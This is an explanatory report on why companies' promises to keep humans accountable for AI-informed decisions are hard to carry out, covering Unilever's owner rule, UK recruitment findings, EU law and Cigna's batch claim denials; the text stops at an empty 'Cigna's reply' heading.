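# Why a company's commitment to keep humans accountable for AI-informed decisions is hard to put into practice

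## What companies promise and what accountability requires

Companies use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to interview, which insurance claims to pay and which borrowers to refuse. An *AI-informed decision* is any decision for which an AI system supplied a score, recommendation or draft, regardless of who formally made the decision. Many companies that build or use such systems have published principles under which people stay in charge of these decisions or answer for them. The principles are usually a sentence or two long, and companies differ in what they expect of the person involved.

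### The promises

Bosch, the German engineering group, makes one of the most sweeping promises. Its code of ethics for AI is based on the maxim that humans should be "the ultimate arbiter of any AI-based decisions". Volkmar Denner, then the chief executive, presented the code at the company's annual conference on connected devices in Berlin. The code governs AI in Bosch's products, so the promise is more about what the company sells than about how its managers hire or promote people.

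Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states, "People should be accountable for AI systems," but does not specify who is accountable for a single decision made with one. A Microsoft training text, *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*, goes further, saying that AI systems should not be "the final authority on any decision that impacts people's lives" and that human review should accompany every decision that uses AI. Yet it also allows for cases where a company has to automate decisions, and there it asks only that experts can inspect the output and resolve problems. It holds the people who design and deploy a system accountable for how it operates, and employees accountable for the consequential decisions they base on its results. It is unclear which of them is accountable when an employee follows a bad recommendation.

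In 2018 Google listed "Be accountable to people" among seven objectives for its AI. It said this meant allowing for feedback, explanations and appeal, and keeping the technology under "appropriate human direction and control". Google revised the list in February 2025, and its *AI Principles* now commit the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The word "accountable" no longer appears. The revised principles are still in use, and Google published a report in 2026 on how it applies them. The loss of explanations and appeal seems more serious than the loss of the word, because those provisions gave an affected person something to ask for, whereas the 2018 text never identified anyone at Google who would answer for anything.

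A page of internal IBM training material from 1979 says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and concludes that it must therefore never make management decisions. The page's origin is poorly documented. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Simon Willison traced the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, a flood destroyed it in 2019, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy. Doug Bonderud still opens *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, with the line. He then asks whether companies should use AI for management decisions and answers "Maybe".

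These statements mix three different promises. The 1979 line requires a person to make the decision, as does Bosch's maxim if read literally. Google's "oversight" requires someone who can step in, and Microsoft's "accountable" requires someone who answers for the decision afterwards. A company can keep any one of these promises and break the others. For example, a clerk may approve every case without ever having to explain one, or a director may resign over a system she had no means of stopping.

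### In command, in the loop, on the loop

Bosch's *In brief*, a summary of the code, describes three arrangements that give the human "arbiter" very different amounts of control. With a *human in command*, the AI product is only a tool, and people decide at all times when and how to use its results. With a *human in the loop*, people can directly influence or change the product's decisions. With a *human on the loop*, people set the parameters during design and delegate the decisions to the product, and anyone affected by a decision can appeal for review.

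Suppose a product with a human on the loop turns down a thousand requests and twenty people appeal. A person then reviews those twenty decisions, while the only human contribution to the other 980 is what the designers decided beforehand. A customer who does not know she can appeal has no arbiter in any ordinary sense. Bosch's position is coherent if "ultimate" means "available on request", though many readers of the maxim would probably expect more.

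Companies also differ in how they use the phrase "humans in the loop". Bonderud applies it both to staff approving an action before the AI takes it and to staff occasionally checking the AI's results afterwards. Microsoft uses it for reporting to experts and involving them in decisions about running the model. The phrase is more useful in a narrower sense, for an arrangement in which a person can approve or change the AI's output in each case. The *reviewer* is the person who sees that output and accepts or changes it, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. Some companies, such as Unilever, which does so for every system, also record an *owner*, who is answerable for an AI system as a whole but may never see an individual case.

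UK data protection law's test for whether review is real is *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person took part in the decision and did more than apply the machine's result. An *AI agent* plans and carries out actions over several steps, such as changing a database or making a payment. The test is harder to apply to agents because there may be no single output for a reviewer to approve.

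### What makes someone accountable

Bosch's arrangements determine who can control an outcome, but none of them makes anyone accountable by itself. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written with the European Union's institutions in mind, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

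Those consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to loss of reputation. Bovens says they must be possible, though the forum need not impose them every time. Without that possibility, the actor is only supplying information. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability, since a company can publish a long report that nobody in particular has the standing to question. Bovens treats control as a broader concept that includes orders and rules directing conduct in advance, while accountability concerns what someone has already done.

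Under this definition, Microsoft's principle has an actor ("people") but no forum. Google's 2018 objective has a forum of sorts, the people whom the technology affects, but it makes AI the actor accountable to them. Part of the trouble is that "accountability" is also used as praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation or official, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. Companies mostly claim the virtue in their principles, but whether the mechanism exists depends on practical arrangements, such as who keeps the records and who can demand to see them.

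Accountability is also easy to confuse with causing an outcome, moral blame and liability. An engineer who mislabels a column of data may cause a wrong decision without anyone asking her to explain it. Blame may or may not follow from an account, since a manager can have to justify an error and turn out to have acted sensibly. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, guidance from the intergovernmental economic organisation, similarly distinguishes causal responsibility, liability and accountability. Its idea of accountability is looser than Bovens's. It expects organisations to explain their decisions and act on bad outcomes, but its definition does not include a forum that asks questions or a possible sanction.

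### Liability without a named person

A German judgment against Google illustrates how a court can hold a company liable without considering the role of its staff. LG München I (2026), a decision of 28 May by a regional court in Munich, concerned AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. In January 2026, a search for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. The system had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and the article it listed as its first source did not mention the publisher.

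The publisher and an affiliated company complained on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The court granted an injunction against most of the contested claims. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the system had composed new assertions instead of listing links, and because only Google can influence the AI and its algorithms. The provision the court applied did not require fault. Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people who make a statement are not normally freed from liability because others can disprove it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

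If Google breaches the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time, or the detention of members of its management, whom the order does not name. The court's reasoning about whose statement this was does not depend on who at Google chose the system, tested it or dealt with the complaint. Bovens calls this strategy *corporate accountability*. The forum treats the organisation as a single actor, so it does not have to work out which official did what. This has advantages for the injured party, who rarely knows how the company divides its work, but it does not fulfil a promise to hold a human accountable.

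The judgment may not be final. Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the decision as part of a line of German rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He concludes that a board can be accountable without understanding every output, as long as it has the means to govern the system. His account of directors' duties is plausible, but it goes beyond the Munich case, which was about a company's published statements. No one reviewed the system's output before it reached the public, and the court did not have to decide what a director should have known.

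### Why a name may not be enough

A company can go further than the law requires and put a person's name beside each decision, but that person may still contribute very little. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, without checking enough. A reviewer may accept a wrong score because it looks authoritative, or overlook a missing document because the system raised no alert. In both cases the file records a human decision. Psychologists have tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to have to justify themselves.

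*Diffuse responsibility* arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that none clearly answers for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A number of people work on a policy, and those who shaped it often leave before its faults become obvious. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." IBM's *Accountability*, guidance for designers and developers, holds "every person involved in the creation of AI at any step" accountable for considering its impact, along with the companies behind it. This may well discourage developers from treating the consequences as someone else's job, but it gives an injured customer nobody to approach first.

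### Four conditions and a refused loan

In the cases that follow, this report tests promises of human accountability against four conditions: a named person, the knowledge and time to judge, the power to change the outcome, and someone to answer to. This is a working test, and neither Bovens nor any of these companies sets it out in this form. Someone to answer to is what Bovens calls the forum, which can question the person, who may then face consequences. The test includes knowledge, time and power because a person cannot sensibly justify a decision that she could neither assess nor alter. Bovens accepts an organisation as the actor, but this test requires a named person because the companies refer to humans and people in their promises.

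A hypothetical loan refusal shows how some of the conditions can be met without the others. Daniel applies to a bank whose scoring system confuses him with another man of the same name who has unpaid debts. The system scores him below the cut-off and recommends refusal. Tom, a loan officer, reviews the file and clicks "agree". Priya, the head of credit modelling, is the recorded owner of the system, and Helen is the executive in charge of lending.

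| Condition | Tom, reviewer | Priya, owner | Helen, executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | Signs the refusal | Appears in the register of AI systems | Appears on the organisation chart |
| Knowledge and time | Has four minutes and sees the score, but not the debts behind it | Understands the system, but never sees Daniel's file | Sees monthly totals |
| Power to change the outcome | Can override, with a written reason and his team leader's signature | Can correct the system for later applicants, but cannot reopen a refusal | Can reopen any refusal that she hears about |
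| Someone to answer to | A team leader who tracks his speed | A committee that looks at average accuracy | The board and the regulator |

Nobody in the table meets all four conditions for Daniel's refusal. If Daniel complains, Tom can truthfully reply that he followed the score, Priya that the system meets its accuracy target, and Helen that a trained officer reviewed the file. The bank could also cite Microsoft's advice, since a person reviewed the decision and a consumer credit expert may well have helped design the system.

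The bank also has little reason to look for the mistake. In Bonderud's article, Pearce treats AI lending as relatively low-stakes, with defaults and legal action as the worst case. Those are the lender's losses, and they do not include wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant.

The bank could make Tom's review meaningful by showing him the debts behind the score, letting him override the system on his own authority, and having someone question him about a sample of his decisions, including those where he agreed with it. That would cost money. If his branch refuses 60 applicants a day, reviewing them takes four hours at four minutes each, but thirty hours, or about four full-time reviewers, at half an hour each. A bank that bought the system to save labour will be tempted to keep the four-minute reviews, and it can still tell Daniel that a human made the decision.

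## Unilever: recording an owner for every AI system

Most published company principles refer to "people" or "humans" without requiring that anyone be named. Unilever, the British consumer goods group, has a more specific rule for its staff: "We will never blame the system; there must be a Unilever owner accountable." Thomas Davenport and Randy Bean described how the company put this rule into practice in *AI Ethics at Unilever*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. They wrote it in 2023, while EU governments were still negotiating the AI Act.

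The article is a friendly account. The people it quotes worked for Unilever or for Holistic AI, the London company that supplies the review software, and Holistic AI promotes the article on its website. The article is good evidence of how Unilever designed the process, but weaker evidence of what owners do once a system is running.

Another Unilever policy requires a human to ultimately make any decision that would significantly affect someone's life. That person can easily be someone other than the AI system's owner. For example, a recruiter who turns down an applicant may never have met the owner of the recruitment system.

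### From proposal to rating

The review starts before anyone builds the system. An employee or supplier submits a proposal through Holistic AI's platform, stating the system's purpose, the business case, who owns the project within Unilever, who is on the team and what data they will use. The form also covers the type of AI, whether an outside vendor is developing it, and how much it will do without a person. Unilever counts any kind of prediction or automation as AI, even a spreadsheet that scores job candidates, so a manager cannot avoid the review by calling the tool something else.

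The platform then scores the proposal for several kinds of risk, including bias, privacy and *efficacy*, which is whether the system does its job. Giles Pavey, then Unilever's global director of data science, gave the example of a cash flow forecast, which may be wrong even if it treats nobody unfairly. This triage gives the project a red, amber or green status. Outside experts assess the more complex cases by hand.

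The proposer then receives a list of risks and possible ways to reduce them. Once the system is built, Unilever or an outside party runs statistical tests for bias and may also check how well it works. The project gets a colour at triage, another after this further analysis and a final one after mitigation. A final red means the system breaks Unilever's standards and should not go into use, and green means it adds no risk.

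An amber rating means that some risk remains, at a level Unilever accepts, and that the business owner is responsible for knowing about it and taking it on. The owner is therefore accountable for a fairly specific risk. If tests show that a recruitment tool gives unreliable scores to people with career breaks, and the tool goes ahead with an amber rating, the owner cannot later claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

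However, a senior executive board, not the owner, makes the final decision on each use. The board includes members from the legal, HR, and data and technology departments. If an amber system harms someone, the owner can point out that the board approved it, and the board can reply that the owner accepted the risk. The board would be an obvious forum, in Bovens's sense, for questioning the owner, but Davenport and Bean do not describe it questioning owners after a launch. They also mention no consequences for an owner whose system goes wrong.

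Debbie Cartledge, who led Unilever's strategy on data and AI ethics, expected software would eventually be able to assess most proposals without a person. That seems reasonable for a stock forecast, although approval would then depend on another machine's score. The review platform would also need an owner under Unilever's definition of AI.

### The attendance selfies

One project shows what the process can change. Unilever sells cosmetics from its own areas in department stores, and a team proposed using computer vision to record sales agents' attendance from a daily selfie. The team hoped the software would later also check whether the agents' appearance was appropriate.

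MIT Sloan Management Review lists this project as one of a handful, out of several hundred, that were rated red. The assessment prompted the team to consider how a fully automated system might affect the agents, in addition to whether it was legal and worked. They concluded that a person should check the photos the software flagged as non-compliant and take responsibility for any action that followed. The project then moved up to amber.

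This is an improvement for an agent whom the software fails to recognise, but how much it helps depends on details that Davenport and Bean do not give. If 5,000 agents send a selfie each day and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, the reviewers will see 50 people a day who did turn up for work. Reviewers will probably clear most of them if they can check the shift rota or call the store, but may not if they see only the photo and the flag. Appearance would be harder still to judge because there is no rota to check it against, and the article does not make clear whether that part of the plan survived.

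Every project with a red rating eventually reached amber, perhaps because the reviewers identified problems early enough for the teams to fix them. The article therefore has no example of the board permanently stopping a project, so it is hard to know how the board would treat a profitable system with a problem that nobody could fix.

### What Unilever has published since

Unilever's *The EU AI Act has arrived*, from 2024, confirms that the review continued. A team of specialists from several departments, together with Holistic AI, was assessing potential new projects before deployment. The team had recently reached 150 "projects assured", and Unilever had more than 500 AI systems in operation. These figures can't be compared directly, because one project may cover several systems and the company does not explain what it counts as "assured". They do not show that every system had been through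 the full process or had an owner.

The 2024 article mentions neither the owner rule nor the traffic-light ratings. Unilever's *Our position on*, a web page of company policies, says that the assurance process is "now part of how we do business" and refers to "Responsible AI" principles without listing them. In its 2025 annual report, Unilever (2026) says that a team of specialists leads its use of AI, supported by "an AI framework and assurance programme". The report also says that, for each principal risk, a framework sets out who manages the overall risk and who manages each control. Unilever may well still apply the owner rule, but the clearest public description of it is about three years old.

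### The usual documents

Unilever's proposal form combines information that other companies often divide among three documents. A *system inventory* lists the AI systems a company uses, normally with an owner for each. An *impact assessment* describes whom a system could affect and how, what the company will do about it, and who will oversee the system in use. A *responsibility table* sets out, for each task, who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult beforehand and whom to inform afterwards. For the selfie system, the table might list attendance clerks as responsible for checking flagged photos and a regional manager as accountable for the checks, with HR consulted and the sales agent informed.

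These documents concern systems and tasks. UK financial firms also have to write down what each senior manager is accountable for. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes identity records for AI agents.

In the 2022 version of its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft required teams to complete an impact assessment early in a system's development and get reviewers' approval before development started. Teams had to update the assessment at least once a year, when they added new uses, and before each new release stage. They also had to identify the people who would oversee and control the system after deployment.

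Microsoft has since restructured the Standard. It now has a chapter on the AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, one on how Microsoft deploys other companies' AI applications. Developers must start by "knowing" the technology, which means working out which capabilities or uses need extra assessment. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements, much as in Unilever's triage. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. It also put more than 450 cases through a separate review for sensitive uses, such as systems that could affect someone's legal status or access to healthcare.

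The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Version 1.0, released in January 2023, calls for an inventory of AI systems, documented roles and responsibilities, and defined processes for human oversight. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

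ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Top management must assign responsibilities, and the organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Certification is evidence that a company has a working management process, but it is little evidence that anyone properly considered a particular decision.

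Some organisations also make sure that owners know about their role. The Open University's *Responsible AI Policy* requires the person with overall responsibility for each use of AI to confirm that they hold this responsibility. This prevents a project team from naming a manager who has never heard of the system.

Naming a single owner also guards against sharing accountability for AI across the whole company, which *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), presents as good practice. CIPL studied 20 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, and reports that they want a culture of shared accountability. Such a culture has the same drawback as IBM's guidance to developers.

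### A sample record

The record below is for an attendance system at a fictional cosmetics company. It combines the main fields of Unilever's form with a few from an impact assessment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Selfie attendance for store sales agents |
| Purpose | Register attendance; no assessment of appearance |
| Owner | Marta Silva, head of store sales; accepted the role on 3 March 2026 |
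| Data | Daily selfies, staff photos, shift rota |
| Supplier and model | Outside vendor; face-matching model, version 4.1 |
| Degree of autonomy | Registers matches automatically; sends mismatches to a person |
| Human oversight | Regional attendance team checks every flagged selfie |
| Remaining risk | More false flags in poor light |
| Rating | Amber |
| Approval | AI review board, 17 March 2026 |
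| Next review | March 2027 |

This record is fairly good because it has a real owner who agreed to the role, a specific remaining risk and a date for the next review. Suppose that in October the software flags Amina, who works at a dimly lit counter. Someone on the attendance team confirms the flag, and she loses a day's pay.

Amina can learn from the record that Marta Silva owns the system and that a board approved it, but not who looked at her selfie, because the record lists only a team for human oversight. The record therefore meets the condition of a *named person* for the system but not for the decision about her pay.

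The record is even less informative about *knowledge and time*. Silva knew in March that poor light caused false flags, but the attendance clerk may not have known, and may have had ten seconds or ten minutes to decide. It is also unclear who has the *power to change the outcome*. Silva can presumably have the system switched off, but the record doesn't show whether she, the clerk or the payroll department can restore Amina's pay. The record also doesn't identify *someone to answer to*. The board approved the system in March, but the record doesn't require it to question Silva in October.

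A longer form would solve only part of this. The company could add a rule on who can reverse a deduction and the name of the executive who reviews Silva's work. But the name of the clerk who judged Amina's selfie belongs in a log of individual cases, along with the time, the information on the screen and the reason for the decision. Companies that keep a careful inventory may not keep such a log.

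### When people, models and suppliers change

Even an accurate record goes out of date as people leave or change jobs. Unilever had about 120,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 96,000 a year later, partly because its ice cream business became a separate company in December 2025. If an ice cream manager owned a system that the rest of Unilever went on using, the owner on file now works for another company. Senior staff change too. Reema Jain had only recently become Unilever's chief information officer when Saran (2026) interviewed her for *How the CIO of Unilever delivers business empathy*. A successor can take over a system rated amber without having accepted the risk behind that rating.

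The system may also change while its record stays the same. In the fictional example, the vendor might replace version 4.1 with version 5 in June, months before the software flags Amina. Microsoft's 2022 rules would have required a new assessment if the company had started to judge agents' appearance, since that would be a new use. They might not have required one for a supplier's update until the annual review. Microsoft now acknowledges that static assessments are less effective for systems whose risks change in use, particularly AI agents that combine several models and tools.

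An outdated version number matters because someone may have to explain an old decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, November 2026) argues that the organisation with the duty to explain often does not hold the evidence. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often do not log the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned a score into a result.

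The threshold alone could explain Amina's flag. If the vendor raised the similarity score needed for a match, her selfie might have passed in May and failed in October. Silva would be accountable for the system, but she could not explain the flag without the vendor's help. The vendor may no longer have the old settings, or may not be contractually required to share them.

Unilever's purchasing shows how many other companies can be involved in a company's AI systems. According to *Delivering efficient global procurement processes with advanced AI technologies*, a project page from Scale AI, a Canadian organisation that supports industrial AI, Unilever is building a procurement platform with Accenture, IVADO Labs, Novacene AI and Larus Technologies. One part lets staff ask AI agents questions, and another forecasts prices and recommends what to do. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Unilever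 also uses Google's Vertex AI in automated checks on whether suppliers meet its quality and sustainability standards.

The headline of Kervin (2026), *AI can speed up procurement, but it doesn't get the final say*, fairly states the principle. The procurement tool she covers helps manage more than $33 billion in annual spending on materials. If a human buyer rejects a supplier on the system's advice and the supplier asks why, the buyer can give her own reasons, but she may need records from several other companies to explain the advice. Unilever can secure those records only by negotiating for them in advance, for example through contracts that require those companies to keep logs and announce model changes.

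### Why the record is still worth keeping

An HR officer can use the record to find Silva's name in a few minutes. Without it, Amina's complaint might go no further than the payroll department. Silva can then ask the attendance team who checked the selfie and the vendor what changed. She may not have the answers, but it is her job to get them, and it would be visible if she didn't. In the Munich case, an internal register could have given Google's complaints staff someone to pass the problem to, although the publisher could not have used it to find a contact at Google.

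The process of recording an owner can also prevent harm. The Unilever team changed the selfie project's design to include human checks after a review that required them to describe the system and its owner. This is only one example, and it comes from a favourable source.

Keeping the record current need not cost much. If confirming the owner and checking the model version takes two hours a year per system, a company with 500 systems needs 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job. Logging who checked each flagged selfie should cost even less, because the clerk has to sign in to see it. Giving that clerk enough time and information to disagree with the software's result costs much more.

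## UK recruiters and a US insurer: reviewers who do not decide

Hiring managers often work much like the attendance clerk at the fictional cosmetics company. Software rates each applicant, and the manager accepts or rejects people from a long list. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spent ten months asking employers how their managers use these ratings. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) reports that many employers were probably letting the software decide, although most believed that a person did. In the United States, journalists found that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing claim denials in batches, apparently without opening the patients' files.

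### What employers believed

To find employers likely to use automated recruitment, the ICO searched the web, read case studies on the websites of more than ten suppliers, and checked privacy notices and careers pages. It contacted 37 employers across a range of sectors and held 16 video meetings and 21 discussions by correspondence. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also read privacy notices and risk assessments.

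Employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate posts, where a CV may not reveal much. The tools scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and games designed to assess personality. Most employers told the ICO that the tool only supported a human decision, because hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates themselves.

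The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers were likely making decisions about candidates by automation alone. It sent each of them its reasons and recommendations, and all 16 agreed to act. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates.

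The ICO picked companies that seemed likely to use these tools, so its figure of 16 out of 37 cannot be applied to UK employers in general. The study could also understate the problem among such companies, since they took part voluntarily and described their own processes. The ICO did not audit them or examine whether the tools had turned away good candidates. Its evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that employers had a rule requiring managers to review everyone but often could not show that managers followed it. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

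### Red, amber and green

The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can also read the candidates' answers, and she was trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each one.

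Suppose Leila and Owen apply for the same job, and the tool rates Leila green and Owen red. The manager reads Leila's answers, compares them with her CV and invites her to an interview, but rejects Owen after two seconds. Only Leila has received a human decision, although both applicants went through the same process with the same manager. If Owen asks whether a person rejected him, the employer would be wrong to say yes, even though it can point to the training, the dashboard and the click.

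Reviewing only the high scorers also hides the tool's mistakes about low scorers. If the tool overrates Leila, the manager may notice when reading her answers or meeting her, but nobody is likely to find out if it underrates Owen. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment saved time and improved retention by filtering for the "right" candidates early. They may well be right about retention, but they could only observe the people they hired, so they could not know how many equally good candidates the tool had rejected.

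The scores themselves can be unreliable. *Humanless Resources* (2026), an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms by the campaign group Privacy International, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than human-written ones, even though they lacked obvious information. Two platforms are a small sample, and the suppliers may have changed their software since. But if a tool's scores vary like this, whether a candidate near the boundary between amber and red gets a proper review or a two-second glance could depend on chance.

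The manager's behaviour is easy to understand when there are many applicants. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose its tool rates 1,000 candidates green, 2,000 amber and 7,000 red, meaning unsuitable. At five minutes each, the manager would need 83 hours to review the green candidates and another 583 hours, or more than 15 weeks of her working time, to review the red ones. If she spends two seconds on each red candidate, she can reject them all in under four hours. She probably has enough good candidates for the 100 roles before she reaches them.

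### What "meaningful" means in UK law

Since 5 February 2026, article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes scoring candidates' suitability. The rules cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and the ICO considers recruitment decisions likely to have one.

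The article does not define "meaningful". The ICO asks whether a person has real *influence* on the outcome while it can still change, and the *authority*, *discretion* and *competence* to depart from the tool's result. Owen's manager would have influence if she considered his application before the rejection went out. She would have authority if the employer let her move a red candidate forward, and discretion if she could weigh things the tool did not score. To be competent, she would need to understand both the job and what the score measures.

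The manager in the ICO's example may have had all of this on paper, but her review still fails because she applied the red rating without considering whether it was appropriate. Allowing managers to override ratings is therefore not enough for an employer to pass the test. The employer also needs some evidence that managers consider the ratings they leave unchanged.

People who design or configure a scoring tool do not count as meaningfully involved, because they do that work long before the tool assesses a particular candidate. Bosch's "human on the loop" therefore does not provide meaningful involvement for candidates who never appeal. However, software that rejects applicants who answer "no" to a simple screening question, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, is enforcing a fixed rule, and the ICO does not treat the result as a decision.

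Of the four conditions, the legal test covers power and knowledge, and it implies enough time to judge. It doesn't require a named person, or anyone for that person to answer to. A manager could read every application carefully, satisfy article 22A, and never have to justify a rejection to anyone.

### When the score is the decision

In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, the EU's highest court looked instead at how much the outcome depends on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about the data behind her score, it gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

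The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in borrowers' legal protection, because the lender usually cannot explain how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could explain it but would not have to under the rules on automated decisions.

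UK courts are not bound by the SCHUFA ruling, and it would probably make little difference for someone like Owen. The two approaches could give different results for a manager who reads every application but nearly always agrees with the tool. Under the ICO's test, her decisions would probably count as human, while a court following SCHUFA might still ask whether the score had effectively settled them.

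The ICO criticised some UK employers for referring candidates to the tool supplier's privacy notice, because this suggests that the supplier, rather than the employer, is accountable. In the EU, a supplier of candidate scores might have duties of its own under SCHUFA if employers draw strongly on those scores, although a court would first have to extend the ruling from credit to recruitment.

The EU version of the law is also stricter about automated decisions made without a human reviewer. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that lack meaningful human involvement (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking that article and for giving drivers too little information. According to a summary by the European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*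 (2026), Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed. The company, rather than a named manager, would pay the fine.

### Competent overseers, from December 2027

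The EU's AI Act will add duties that concern reviewers. It treats most AI used to filter applications or evaluate candidates as *high-risk*, so two articles on human oversight apply. Article 14 applies to the *provider*, usually the company that develops the tool. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

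Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, which in recruitment is the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months. These logs could help Owen find out what happened if they record the manager's actions as well as the tool's.

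These articles were due to apply to recruitment tools from August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. The rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Data protection authorities will act sooner. They have chosen recruitment using AI for their coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, an announcement by the French regulator CNIL.

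Article 26 comes closer to meeting the four conditions than article 22A because it requires the employer to choose particular people and equip them. But it sets no minimum time per case, and a company could argue for years about what "necessary support" includes. Splitting duties between provider and deployer also doesn't ensure that anyone sees the whole process. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe an assessment of a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. They warn that oversight can exist in principle but fail to match how people make decisions in practice. They propose mapping each step to show what information reaches whom and what that person does with it. A map of Owen's rejection would show that his answers reached the dashboard and went no further.

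### Cigna: 100 hours for 300,000 refusals

Unlike the recruitment process, Cigna's claims process attached a named person to the decision. In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, one of the company's medical directors, signed the letter. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

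The refusals came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims for any test or procedure not listed for the patient's diagnosis, and medical directors then signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

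According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

A few doctors signed most of the refusals. Dopke rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Richard Capek handled more than 80,000 over the same period, and Paul Rossi denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year. If all the figures cover the same two months, the three account for almost nine in ten of the 300,000 refusals.

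At 50 claims in ten seconds, a doctor would have had a fifth of a second for each, too little time to read a patient's name, so the 1.2-second average does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. The figures also do not show what share of all claims PxDx refused, because it is unclear how many it approved.

The savings help to explain why the reviews were so short. An ordinary refusal, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, said that paying small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it went on to add the test. An ordinary review of each claim would have cost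 more than that, so the savings depended on doctors not doing the review that their signatures implied.

### Cigna's reply

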